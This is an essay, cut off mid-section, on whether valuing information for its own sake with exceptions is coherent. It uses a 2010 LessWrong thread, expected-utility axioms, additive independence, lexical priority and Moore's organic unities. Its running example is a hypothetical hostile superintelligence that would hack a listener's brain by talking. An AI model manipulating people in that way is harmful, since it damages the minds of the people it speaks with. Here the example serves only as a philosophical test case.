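# Valuing information for its own sake, with exceptions: whether conditional terminal values are coherent and useful

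## The claim that information is valuable for its own sake, with exceptions

People value information for its own sake when they want to know something without planning to use the answer. Many people want to know how old the universe is, or what happened to a lost expedition, in this way. A traveller who looks up a train time, by contrast, wants it only to catch the train, and loses interest if the trip is cancelled.

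Hardly anyone who claims to value information for its own sake means it without exception. Someone may value truth for its own sake except when it would damage her mind or is someone else's secret. Such exceptions are easy to understand for something valued only as a means, since a means can stop working, but harder to understand for something valued for itself. If its value doesn't come from anything outside it, it seems odd that a change outside it could remove that value. A sceptic may suspect that the person is only saying indirectly that she cares about other things too. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together, offers a way to check whether the sceptic is right.

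### The exchange of April 2010

In April 2010, CannibalSmith, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, asked for help building a case that information is a terminal value without exception. A terminal value is something an agent wants for itself and not for what it leads to. An instrumental value is the worth a thing has because it makes other valued outcomes more likely. CannibalSmith gave two equivalent statements of the claim, that all information is inherently good and that we must gather and preserve information for its own sake. The test cases were deliberately hard and included viruses, forbidden books, shocking material and research on race. CannibalSmith argued that when information does harm, whoever misuses it is at fault.

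One commenter agreed that information was a terminal value, at least for them, but thought that mind-damaging truths, if there are any, must be an exception. The commenter asked whether it would have positive value for you to know what a hostile superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would say to you if it wanted to hack your brain.

Another commenter disagreed, writing, "I don't think the idea of a conditional terminal value is very useful." The commenter argued that someone who holds information as a terminal value does want to know what the superintelligence would say, but also has other terminal values that weigh against learning it and probably win. Those other values already account for mind damage to the extent that the person considers it bad, so adding an exception is unnecessary.

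This is a good argument, and it applies more widely than it first seems to. The commenter allowed for one kind of agent that might have nothing to weigh against the dangerous truth, an agent whose only terminal value is information and for whom learning this truth has no effect on gathering the rest. The second condition matters a lot, because a wrecked mind learns very little. If learning one truth today meant losing ten thousand later, an agent that valued only information would turn it down, without needing an exception or a second value.

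The weak point is the word "probably". If the other considerations only probably outweigh the value of the information, then a sufficiently wonderful truth could outweigh them, and the agent should let the superintelligence speak. Someone who insists on the exception may mean to deny this and say that a truth has no value to her at all if learning it means losing her mind.

### Terminal values and whole outcomes

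Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, set out the terms that the commenters were using. In his example, a man's sister has flesh-eating pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants her to live, and English uses the verb "want" for both. But he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. He values her life without looking to any further consequence.

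Yudkowsky then found a problem with his own definition. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while, but he would not give her the penicillin. So his wish for her to live seems to depend on consequences. It is common sense that this doesn't make the wish merely instrumental, and he used a little mathematics to explain why.

The mathematics has four parts: a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a set of probabilities for each outcome given each action. An outcome here is a full description of how things turn out, in every respect the agent cares about. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

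$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} P(O \mid A)\,U(O)$$

The agent picks the action for which this sum is highest. In Yudkowsky's numbers, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. Her probability of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it, so the brother gives it. This rule is standard. The handbook chapter *Decision Theory* has the same one, except that it attaches the probabilities to states of the world, such as whether a boat is seaworthy.

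Utility belongs to outcomes, and expected utility belongs to actions. Yudkowsky compares them to wind speed and temperature, which are different things even though both are written as numbers. This distinction resolves the black hole puzzle. "Sister recovers, and then the Earth disappears" is a single outcome with its own utility. Suppose that utility is −1,000 and that only a cure by penicillin sets off the black hole. Giving the drug now has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 0 = −900, while withholding it still has 0.3, so the brother withholds it. He still values his sister's life for its own sake, but the outcome in which penicillin saves her also contains something much worse.

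This answers several objections from the 2010 thread. One commenter argued that information can't be a terminal value because people have other things to do with their time, and another pointed out that the resources we spend on disk space might do more good elsewhere. Both points are true, but they are compatible with the claim. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, whether strongly or weakly, and an agent can have many terminal values that compete for its time and resources.

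It also explains why we should expect *instrumental* values to have exceptions. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a shortcut in planning. Getting into the car usually leads to chocolate, so a planner can aim at getting into the car and stop thinking about chocolate for a while. The planner should drop the shortcut when getting into the car wouldn't lead to chocolate, which is why nobody who wants to drive to the shop rips the car door off with a steam shovel.

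CannibalSmith's best argument was instrumental. CannibalSmith argued that we should gather and keep all information because we can't know what we will need and could never recreate much of it. Another commenter noticed that somebody who wanted information for its own sake would have no reason to mention future needs, and CannibalSmith conceded having misused the term.

Even the instrumental claim fails if it has to hold every time. One commenter described an urn of red and blue balls. Someone who gives red a 40% chance on the next draw pulls out a red ball, puts it back, and raises her estimate to 60%. The next ball is blue, so her prediction would have been more accurate if she had never seen the first ball. Looking was still sensible given what she knew at the time.

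One commenter in the thread made the more troubling suggestion that people may be wrong about which kind of value they have. Information helps with nearly everything, so a reasoner with limited time might treat it as a terminal value just to save effort. The commenter compared information to a genie's bottle, which makes almost any wish easier to satisfy but isn't the thing you wished for. Some people who profess a love of truth "with exceptions" may be in this position. Their exceptions would then be cases where a good shortcut stops working, rather than exceptions to a terminal value. Yudkowsky thinks it is hard work for anyone to find out which of their values are terminal, so a person's own testimony doesn't settle the matter.

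### Bits, true belief and usable knowledge

The thread also never quite agreed on what information is. In information theory, it is a quantity measured in bits and has nothing to do with meaning. Bits are a poor thing to value for their own sake, because an agent that valued them would have no special reason to build libraries. One commenter asked why the bits in an animal's DNA should be worth more than the bits in the structure of a particular rock. Another brought up the output of a random number generator left running for a year. A third observed that the universe already stores the greatest possible amount of information about itself, and that anything we write down about it overwrites some of the original.

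The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on information separates the study of data in general from the study of semantic information, which involves meaning and truthfulness. Philosophers dispute whether semantic information must be true. *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (Floridi 2005) argues that it must, whereas the standard definition requires only meaningful data. On Floridi's view, a well-formed falsehood isn't information at all. A true sentence in a book that nobody opens is still information, but true belief also requires a reader who understands and accepts the sentence.

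When commenters pressed the point, CannibalSmith settled on "readable, usable, computable information", the kind that could turn into knowledge, and compared the project to compressing the universe like an mp3. This is closer to what people ordinarily prize. The trouble is the word "usable". One commenter had already warned that if we throw out trivia, such as the position of every oxygen atom in a room, and keep only what is useful, the claim shrinks to the remark that useful information is useful. (Whether such pointless truths have any value of their own is a separate dispute.)

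The exemption for mind-damaging truths makes sense only for true belief. Stored information harms nobody until somebody takes it in, and what a brain-hacking machine would say is hardly usable knowledge for the person whose mind it has wrecked. The exemption rules out knowing such a truth but leaves open whether to keep it in a locked archive. A commenter who worried about harmful ideas that spread from mind to mind first thought that we should destroy them, then wondered whether to keep a record to protect people later. CannibalSmith's phrase "gather and preserve" combined knowing and storing, though an agent could easily care about one and not the other. The mathematics allows this because outcomes can differ in what the archive holds as well as in what the agent believes.

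### What "except" can mean

Someone might value true belief for its own sake except in some circumstance, which this report calls the exception condition. The word "except" has at least three possible meanings here.

An exception can mean that something else *outweighs* the value of the information. Suppose a football fan is driving home during a match. She wants to know the score for its own sake, just as much as she would at home, but she doesn't check her phone because looking at it while driving could kill someone. If she says that she likes to know the score except when she is driving, she means that the danger of checking outweighs the value of knowing, which is unchanged.

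The exception condition can also *cancel* the value, so that the information adds nothing to the outcome while the condition holds. For example, a crossword solver values for its own sake any answer she works out herself. When she gives up on the last clue and reads the answer on the solutions page, it does her no harm, but it has no value for her either.

An exception condition can also *reverse* the value of information, so that having it makes the outcome worse while the condition holds. For example, a woman who likes to know about her friends' lives comes across something that one of them has tried to keep private. She thinks it is worse that she knows, even if the friend never finds out and nothing comes of it. She regrets the knowledge itself, not a separate harm that outweighs its value.

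Most of the counterexamples in the 2010 thread can be explained by saying that the bad consequences of the information outweigh its value. One commenter asked whether a spy should want to know the purpose of her mission when the enemy may catch and interrogate her. Another pointed to the rules on what a jury may hear, and another to the evil of telling Hitler how to build a nuclear bomb. In each case the problem is what the knowledge would lead to, and nothing suggests that it has lost whatever value it had for its own sake.

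The mind-damaging truth is less clear, because all three meanings fit it. The damage is bad on all three, but knowing the truth may still have some value, have none, or leave the learner worse off than the damage alone would. The commenter who asked for an exception didn't say which meaning they intended. The commenter who rejected it assumed that the truth keeps its value and the damage outweighs it, and on that assumption was plainly right that the exception is redundant.

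Ordinary behaviour often doesn't show which meaning applies. For example, a person may refuse to hear how a film ends. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would call information bad when it prevents a pleasant surprise, which sounds like reversal. It could just as well be outweighing, if knowing the ending keeps its usual value but the surprise is worth more. She would refuse in both cases, and the difference shows only in how she ranks outcomes where the surprise is gone whether or not she knows the ending.

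Yudkowsky's device gives the whole outcome "sister recovers, Earth disappears" a single number, and we can't tell from that number alone whether the sister's life still counted for something.

### Coherence and usefulness

The commenter who rejected the exception called it not very useful, which is different from calling it incoherent. A value with an exception is coherent if an agent that maximises expected utility could have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with whether an agent's attitudes are consistent with one another and not with which values are appropriate. An exception can meet that standard even if it is strange, squeamish or shared by nobody else. It would fail if it led the agent to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A.

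Stating the exception is useful only if it adds something for a listener who already knows everything else the person cares about. If "except" means that other values outweigh the value of information, that value is as coherent as the brother's wish to save his sister, and the sceptic is right to suspect that the exception adds nothing. If "except" means that the value is cancelled or reversed, the exception adds something that the list of her other values leaves out, but she then has to explain how a thing she wants for itself can be worth nothing, or less than nothing, because of its circumstances.

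## How a utility function represents an exception

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if some utility function describes all of its preferences between gambles. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists whenever those preferences satisfy four conditions, known as axioms. An ordinary exception breaks none of these axioms, so a terminal value can have one and still be coherent in this sense, though some absolute exceptions do break one.

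### The four axioms

A gamble is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, including an option that leads to one outcome for certain.

The Completeness axiom requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* gives the usual defence of Transitivity. An agent that violates it may willingly swap A for B and B for C, then pay to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money.

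Continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between having the middling outcome for certain and gambling between the other two. No outcome can therefore be so terrible that the agent would reject every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance.

Suppose two options lead to the same outcome if a coin lands heads. Under independence, the agent should choose between them based only on what happens if it lands tails.

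An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it always maximises the expected value of some utility function. The agent's preferences between gambles fix the numbers in that function, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In an example from *Decision Theory*, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

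The four axioms constrain how preferences between gambles fit together, but they place no limit on what an outcome may contain. "She learns the truth and keeps her mind" is one outcome and "she learns the truth and loses her mind" is another, and she may put them anywhere on her scale. The theorem also works in reverse, so whatever numbers are assigned to the outcomes, an agent that maximises the average of those numbers will satisfy all four axioms. An exception is a pattern in the numbers, so it can't be incoherent in this sense.

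The Independence axiom is about things that can't both happen, such as what follows heads and what follows tails in a coin toss. A truth and the damage it does happen in the same outcome, so the axiom doesn't apply to how they combine. The axiom's name may obscure this, since it suggests that the value of one thing mustn't depend on another.

Leonard Savage's version of the theory, from 1954, comes closer to ruling exceptions out. Savage separated outcomes from states of the world, meaning the features of the world that the agent can't control, and required the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. If mind damage were a state, an agent that wanted truth only while undamaged would break this rule. But the agent cares about the damage, so the damage belongs in the outcome, and Savage's rule then causes no trouble. (How freely an agent may redescribe its outcomes is a harder question.)

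### Three agents that refuse the same truth

Each of the three meanings of "except" (the value of the information is outweighed, cancelled or reversed) corresponds to a different utility function. Let *I* be 1 if the agent learns a certain truth and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be 1 if the agent's mind is damaged and 0 otherwise. Learning the truth raises an undamaged agent's utility by 3, and the damage alone lowers its utility by 10.

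$$\text{Outweighed:}\quad U = 3I - 10D$$

$$\text{Cancelled:}\quad U = 3I(1-D) - 10D$$

$$\text{Reversed:}\quad U = 3I(1-D) - 2ID - 10D$$

The factor (1 − *D*) works as a switch. It is 1 while the mind is intact, which leaves the truth worth 3, and 0 once the mind is damaged, which leaves the truth worth nothing. The term −2*ID* makes a difference only when truth and damage occur together, and then it takes away a further 2. The formulas give these utilities to the four possible outcomes:

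| Outcome | Outweighed | Cancelled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truth, no damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, no damage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Damage, no truth | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Truth and damage | −7 | −10 | −12 |

Only the last row differs. Call the agents with these functions the outweighing agent, the cancelling agent and the reversing agent.

Suppose the hostile superintelligence from the 2010 thread offers to speak. Listening brings both the truth and the damage, while refusing brings neither. Refusing has utility 0 for all three agents, and listening has utility −7, −10 or −12, so they all refuse. The 2010 commenter who called the exception unnecessary was thinking about this choice, and the exception does make no difference to it.

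The cancelling agent also shows why the Independence axiom doesn't rule out exceptions. Suppose a coin toss brings damage without truth on heads, and on tails the agent can learn the truth safely if it has chosen to. Choosing to learn raises its expected utility from −5 to −3.5. If heads brought no damage, choosing to learn would raise its expected utility from 0 to 1.5. The gain is 1.5 either way, because damage on heads can't cancel the value of a truth the agent learns only on tails.

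### Three choices that tell them apart

Suppose first that the agent cannot prevent the damage. For example, an illness is about to damage its mind, and somebody offers it the truth, which will do no further harm. The outweighing agent accepts, since −7 is better than −10. The cancelling agent is indifferent. The reversing agent refuses, since −12 is worse than −10.

The best question to ask somebody who claims an exception is whether she would still want to know the truth if she were going to lose her mind anyway. The question helps only if the damage would leave her able to know the truth. If the illness would leave her unable to understand anything, no outcome contains both the truth and the damage, so the three functions never differ.

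The agents also differ if the superintelligence repeats its offer with a truth worth 12 instead of 3. The outweighing agent now listens, because 12 − 10 = 2 is better than 0. The cancelling agent would still lose 10 and gain nothing, and the reversing agent would end up at −12. The 2010 commenter's "probably" fits the outweighing agent, which will give up its mind for any truth worth more than 10. If the damage is certain, the other two will refuse however valuable the truth is.

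This test is less reliable than the first. An outweighing agent that assigned the damage a utility of −1,000 would also refuse a truth worth 12, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it had an exception. When the damage will happen whatever the agent chooses, it lowers the utility of both options equally and can't cause this mistake.

The last test uses gambles. Each of these gives a half chance of learning the truth and a half chance of damage:

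- **Together:** an even chance of truth with damage, or of neither.
- **Apart:** an even chance of truth without damage, or of damage without truth.

The outweighing agent is indifferent between the gamble that brings truth and damage together, with expected utility (−7 + 0)/2 = −3.5, and the gamble that keeps them apart, with expected utility (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. The cancelling agent prefers them apart, at −3.5 against −5. The reversing agent has the same preference more strongly, at −3.5 against −6. Both of these agents prefer to learn the truth when their minds are intact, because when their minds are damaged, the truth has no value for the cancelling agent and negative value for the reversing agent.

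The gambles also reveal a difference that the other tests can miss. For example, an agent might value the truth at 3 when its mind is intact and at 2 when its mind is damaged, so that *U* = 3*I* − 10*D* − *ID*. If the damage is coming anyway, this agent learns the truth, just as the outweighing agent does. But it isn't indifferent between the gambles, because the one that keeps truth and damage together is worth −4 to it and the one that separates them is worth −3.5. Damage reduces the value of the truth without removing it. Few people would use the word "except" for this, since the agent always wants to know.

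### Additive independence

Decision theorists had used pairs of gambles like these long before the 2010 thread. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined what it means for valued things to be independent of one another by an agent's indifference between special pairs of gambles. He proved that if the agent is indifferent in the required way, its utility function is a sum with a separate term for each thing:

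$$\varphi(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \varphi_1(x_1) + \dots + \varphi_n(x_n)$$

With only truth and damage to consider, the proof takes two lines. Write *U*(1,0) for the utility of truth without damage, and so on. Indifference between the two gambles means that

$$U(1,1) + U(0,0) = U(1,0) + U(0,1)$$

Utility is additive when each thing contributes the same amount whatever else is the case. If we set *U*(0,0) to zero, as we can, the utility of having both the truth and the damage is then the utility of the truth alone plus the utility of the damage alone.

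Fishburn's theorem doesn't restrict what the valued things are, so it applies to truths and minds as well as to prices and colours. He observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly. The 2010 reply also relies on it, because it adds up the considerations for and against learning the dangerous truth, which makes sense only if they can be added.

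The condition is now called *additive independence*, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook on decisions with several objectives is a standard reference for it. Bacchus and Grove (2013) draw on that book in *Graphical models for preference and utility*. They define things as additively independent for an agent if the agent is always indifferent between two gambles that give each thing the same probability, even when the gambles give combinations of those things different probabilities. They also state that this holds if and only if the agent's utility function is a sum.

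Their example is a person who gives utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a chance of 1/4, for an expected utility of 2. Another gives an even chance of both or neither, for an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles offer a half chance of health and a half chance of wealth, yet she prefers the second. Health and wealth are worth more to her together than separately, whereas for the cancelling and reversing agents, truth and damage are worse together than separately. (Philosophers have a name for wholes whose value isn't the sum of the values of their parts, organic unities.)

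She prefers wealth to poverty whether she is healthy or ill, but wealth is worth 3 to her if she is healthy and only 1 if she is ill. Bacchus and Grove say that wealth is *utility independent* of health in this case, because her preferences between gambles on wealth are the same whether her health is fixed as good or bad. Utility independence is a weaker condition than additive independence, and *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* shows that additive utility is a special case of the more general functions that utility independence allows.

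The weaker condition gives the word "exception" a fairly exact meaning. Any of the agents above has a utility function that we can write as

$$U = -10D + g(D)\,I$$

where *g*(*D*) is what the truth is worth given the state of the agent's mind. While the mind is intact, *g* is 3 for every agent. Once the mind is damaged, *g* is 3 for the outweighing agent, 2 for the agent whose interest in truth diminishes, 0 for the cancelling agent and −2 for the reversing agent. Truth is utility independent of damage only if *g* is always positive. So a value has an exception, in the sense that matters here, when utility independence fails. If only additive independence fails, the value rises or falls with the circumstances, but the agent wants the thing in all of them.

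Failures of the stronger kind are familiar outside philosophy. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions a diner whose preference between red and white wine depends on the main course, but sets such cases aside on the grounds that most decision problems don't contain them. If that is right, it is better to start by doubting that "except" adds anything, and anyone who claims an exception should have to show that her preferences fail the tests.

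### Why rescaling doesn't help

A sceptic might suspect that the difference between these agents is an accident of how we write the numbers down. Perhaps a better scale would turn the cancelling agent's utility function into a sum. To check this, take the quantity that the two gambles compare:

$$U(1,1) + U(0,0) - U(1,0) - U(0,1)$$

It is 0 for the outweighing agent, −3 for the cancelling agent and −5 for the reversing agent. Utilities can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to them all. Multiplying by 4 turns these figures into 0, −12 and −20. Adding a constant leaves them unchanged, because it is added twice and subtracted twice. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect whether a figure is zero or negative.

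The same reasoning explains what "worth nothing" means on a scale with no natural zero. The truth is worth nothing to the cancelling agent when damage with the truth and damage without it have equal utility, and they remain equal on every scale.

Other transformations, such as taking logarithms, can turn products into sums, but they alter the agent's preferences between gambles. *Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with two pairs of outcomes, one numbered 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. An even gamble on the first pair averages 3 and an even gamble on the second averages 2.5, so the agent prefers the first. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the agent now prefers the second.

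No sum could represent the cancelling agent's preferences, even if we ignored gambles and considered only how it ranks the outcomes. The agent prefers the truth when its mind is intact, so the term for truth would have to be positive. But it is indifferent to the truth when its mind is damaged, so the same term would also have to be zero. An agent for which damage only diminishes the value of truth ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the outweighing agent, so only its choices between gambles distinguish it from that agent.

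### How far the 2010 reply was right

If a person's utility is additive, the 2010 argument is correct and she needs no exception for mind-damaging truths. Two numbers completely describe the outweighing agent's attitudes: 3 for truth and 10 for damage. Adding "except when it damages my mind" would give us no new information, and could mislead us into thinking that the agent doesn't value the truth once the damage is unavoidable.

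If her utility isn't additive, the argument fails. Even if we know that the truth adds 3 to her utility when she is undamaged and that damage alone lowers her utility by 10, those two numbers don't determine whether the last row of the table should read −7, −10 or −12.

The cancelling agent's function is algebraically the same as *U* = 3*I* − 10*D* − 3*ID*, so the sceptic can reply that the truth always adds 3, damage always subtracts 10, and the agent has one more terminal value, a dislike of knowing this truth with a damaged mind, which subtracts another 3. The truth's value would then be outweighed rather than cancelled. This kind of sum has a precedent in the generalised additive models in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, which allow terms that depend on several things at once.

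But this gives up the original argument, which was that the badness of mind damage already covers the case, because it adds an extra dislike to the list. The addition is also suspicious because its size has to match the value of the truth. When the truth is worth 12, the extra dislike must subtract exactly 12 to cancel it. Adding a dislike that always exactly cancels the truth's value is the same as making an exception.

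The comeback does show that the numbers allow more than one description of the exception. We could say that damage cancels the truth's value for the cancelling agent, or that damage lowers utility by 13 instead of 10 when the truth comes with it. Both descriptions fit the same table and imply the same choices. *Decision Theory* makes the general point that expected utility theory can't describe an agent's reasons for its preferences. We can use the theory to identify an exception in a person's preferences, but she has to explain why it is there.

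### Exceptions that no amount of information can outweigh

Some people use "exception" in a stronger sense, to mean that no amount of truth could make up for the loss of a mind.

If every truth is worth 3 and utility adds these values up, no exception can hold against every amount of information. Four truths are worth 12 and outweigh damage that lowers utility by 10. If the damage lowers utility by a million, 333,334 truths outweigh it. As long as the value of information can grow without limit, enough information will outweigh any finite loss.

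The easiest remedy is to put a ceiling on the value of information. Suppose that *n* truths are together worth

$$V(n) = \frac{9n}{n+2}$$

One truth is worth 3, as before. Four are worth 6, a thousand are worth about 8.98, and the total never reaches 9. Since damage lowers utility by 10, no amount of information can outweigh it. This agent satisfies all four axioms and its utility is additive, so it has no exception in the cancelled or reversed sense. It would still want the truth if its mind were going to be damaged anyway.

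The agent will still risk damage for a single truth worth 3 if the probability of damage is below 30%, because 3 − 10*p* is positive whenever *p* is less than 0.3. If damage subtracted 10,000 instead of 10, the agent would accept only risks below 0.03% for one truth, and it would refuse a risk of 0.09% for a library of any size. We can make the acceptable risk as small as we like by increasing the penalty, but it never reaches zero.

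The cancelling agent behaves worse here. If the value of its information has no ceiling, it still refuses every truth that is certain to damage it, but it accepts an offer of a thousand truths, worth 3,000 in total, with a 99% chance of damage, because the expected utility is 0.01 × 3,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 20.1. Someone who wants to protect her mind needs a ceiling on the value of information or a very large penalty for damage, and cancelling the value of truth in the damaged case provides neither.

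If the agent won't accept any risk of damage, she can give avoiding damage *lexical priority* over information. She compares her options first by their chance of damage and considers information only to break ties, much as words are alphabetized by their second letter only when their first letters match. Giving damage a utility of minus infinity wouldn't work, because every gamble with any chance of damage would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and she couldn't prefer a one-in-a-million risk to certain damage.

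*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines how the axioms are affected when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Suppose that outcome is damage, and the agent must choose between staying safely ignorant and a gamble that brings either the truth or the damage. The agent prefers the gamble if the chance of damage is exactly zero, and prefers to stay ignorant if it is any higher. This violates Continuity, which requires some probability of damage at which the agent is indifferent.

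The other three axioms still hold. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies them still maximises expected utility, except that the utility of each outcome may have to be a list of numbers instead of a single number. In the case Shakerinava and colleagues study, two numbers are enough. The first is 0 for a safe outcome and −1 for the terrible one, and the second measures how good a safe outcome is.

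Their terrible outcome always gets the pair (−1, 0), so a truth can't improve it. Lexical priority doesn't require this, because an agent could instead give each outcome the pair (−*D*, 3*I*). This agent would never risk its mind for a truth, but would still want the truth if its mind were lost anyway. How much priority the agent gives to avoiding damage is therefore separate from whether damage cancels the truth's value.

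Lexical priority would rule out many ordinary activities, because nearly everything carries some risk. *Decision Theory* points out that many people would refuse a gamble between death and ten dollars at any odds, yet would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A reader who cycles to the library similarly accepts a small chance of a head injury to read a book. A lexical agent would stay at home if that were safer by one chance in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that their approach suits only goals that can't be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Most people who say they would never risk their minds for a truth probably give damage a large but finite negative utility.

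Damage also comes in degrees, from a bad night's sleep to the loss of all memory. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have defended lexical utilities as a way to make sense of precaution against catastrophe. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that the theory is far too sensitive to trivial differences in value when harm comes in degrees, and the three replied in 2025. His objection seems serious for mind damage. If every degree of damage has priority, the agent would give up any amount of truth to avoid a slightly worse headache. If only severe damage has priority, the agent must draw a line somewhere, and a tiny difference across it will matter more than any amount of truth.

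A rule to learn as much as possible while keeping the chance of damage at or below 1% violates Independence as well as Continuity, although it looks like a reasonable compromise. Suppose that learning a certain truth carries a 2% chance of damage. The agent refuses to learn it. The agent is then offered a coin toss, with the same truth and the same risk on heads and nothing on tails. The overall chance of damage is now 1%, so the agent accepts. If the coin lands heads and the agent may choose again, it faces a 2% risk and refuses.

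## Whether truth is good for its own sake in every case

We can't use decision theory to determine whether damage takes a truth's value away or leaves that value in place and adds something equally bad. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question since 1903, mostly using beauty, pleasure and famous objects as their examples.

The philosophers' question differs slightly from the decision theorist's, which is about what an agent wants for its own sake. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, and a person can want something for its own sake even if it has no final value. *Intrinsic value*, in the strict sense, is the value a thing has because of what it is like in itself, regardless of its surroundings. Philosophers traditionally treated final and intrinsic value as the same, and the dispute is over whether they are.

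### Moore's organic unities

The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value can't vary with circumstances. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he used this to distinguish intrinsic value from value as a means, which can vary because the same thing may have good effects in some circumstances and bad effects in others. A drug, for example, may cure one patient and poison another.

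This seems to rule out exceptions altogether. But Moore knew that things often seem better in some settings than in others, and he explained this by denying that a whole must be worth the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole *organic* when its value differs from that sum. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) introduces the issue with the example of a human life. A life that starts badly and ends well may be better than one with the same days in the opposite order, in which case the value of a life isn't just the sum of the values of its days.

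His main example was being conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little value, perhaps none, if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness doesn't seem to be worth much by itself either, since being conscious of a dull thing can be worth next to nothing even when the thing isn't bad. Yet being conscious of something beautiful is very good, so its value is greater than the sum of those two small values.

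The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives another example, from W. D. Ross. Suppose one person is good and another is bad, and one of them is happy and the other unhappy. Ross thought it better for the good person to be the happy one. Both arrangements contain the same amounts of goodness and happiness, so the difference in value must come from how they are paired. We can identify the cancelling agent by a similar preference, since it prefers a gamble that keeps truth and damage apart to one that brings them together.

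Moore insisted that a part of an organic whole has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. To infer that a part is valuable because the whole is valuable, he wrote, is like inferring that each of two stones is two because there are two of them. He also distinguished parts from means. People would lose nothing of intrinsic value by giving up a means if they could get the same result without it, but if they take away a part, they no longer have the valuable whole.

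Moore applied this to knowledge in a later chapter, *The Ideal*. He thought knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the best things there are. In his view, appreciating a beautiful thing while correctly believing that it is real is far better than the appreciation and the belief would be separately. He concluded that the love of God may be inferior to the love of another human being if God doesn't exist, even though God would be the more perfect object. He would therefore have rejected CannibalSmith's claim that all information is inherently good, but accepted that the best lives need a good deal of it.

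Moore could describe "information is good unless it damages the mind" in two ways. He could give the truth a constant value of 3 and hold that truth and damage together form a whole worth 3 less than the sum of its parts. Or he could hold that the truth has no value by itself, but that a truth in a sound mind forms a whole worth 3. His remarks on knowledge suggest that he would have put the value in the whole. His test for intrinsic value is to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether it would be good. This test doesn't help us decide between the two descriptions, because a true belief can't exist without a mind to hold it, and that mind must be either sound or damaged.

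Organic unities are disputed, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* examines them sceptically. Someone who rejects them but keeps the rest of Moore's view must hold that the truth's value never changes and that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. In that case, the outweighing agent is the only one of the three whose utilities could match the real values of things.

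### Final value that depends on circumstances

Other philosophers accept *conditionalism*, the view that the final value of the part itself can change with its circumstances. Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) that philosophers had confused whether a thing is valuable as an end or as a means with whether its value comes from its own nature or from its relations to other things. If these are separate questions, a thing could be valuable as an end because of its relations. Her example was a mink coat. People who want one won't take a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer, so they don't want the mink only as a means. Yet nobody would have cared about coats if people didn't feel the cold.

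Shelly Kagan's example was the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan thought the world would still be worse without it. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) added the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They also discussed a wilderness that is valuable because humans have never touched it, and that would keep its value even if nobody could ever go there.

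Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accepted Korsgaard's conclusion but thought one of her arguments for it rested on a confusion. She had argued that if our desires give things their value, that value comes from outside the things. They replied that we should separate the features that make a thing valuable from whatever gives those features their importance. A chess move is legal because of the position on the board, even though only our conventions make such moves legal.

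This distinction matters for damaged minds. Suppose that the damage would also make a woman stop caring about truth. If her attitudes give truth its value, truth could still have value for her then, because the attitudes she has now can extend to situations in which she would no longer have them. She might want her future self to know the truth, just as she might want that self to be treated kindly by people she no longer recognises. An exception therefore requires that she now see no value in knowing the truth with a damaged mind, not just that she expect to lose interest in it.

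Jonas Olson gave three arguments for conditionalism in *Intrinsicalism and Conditionalism about Final Value* (2004). He assumed that a thing's final value is closely tied to the attitudes it is appropriate to take towards it.

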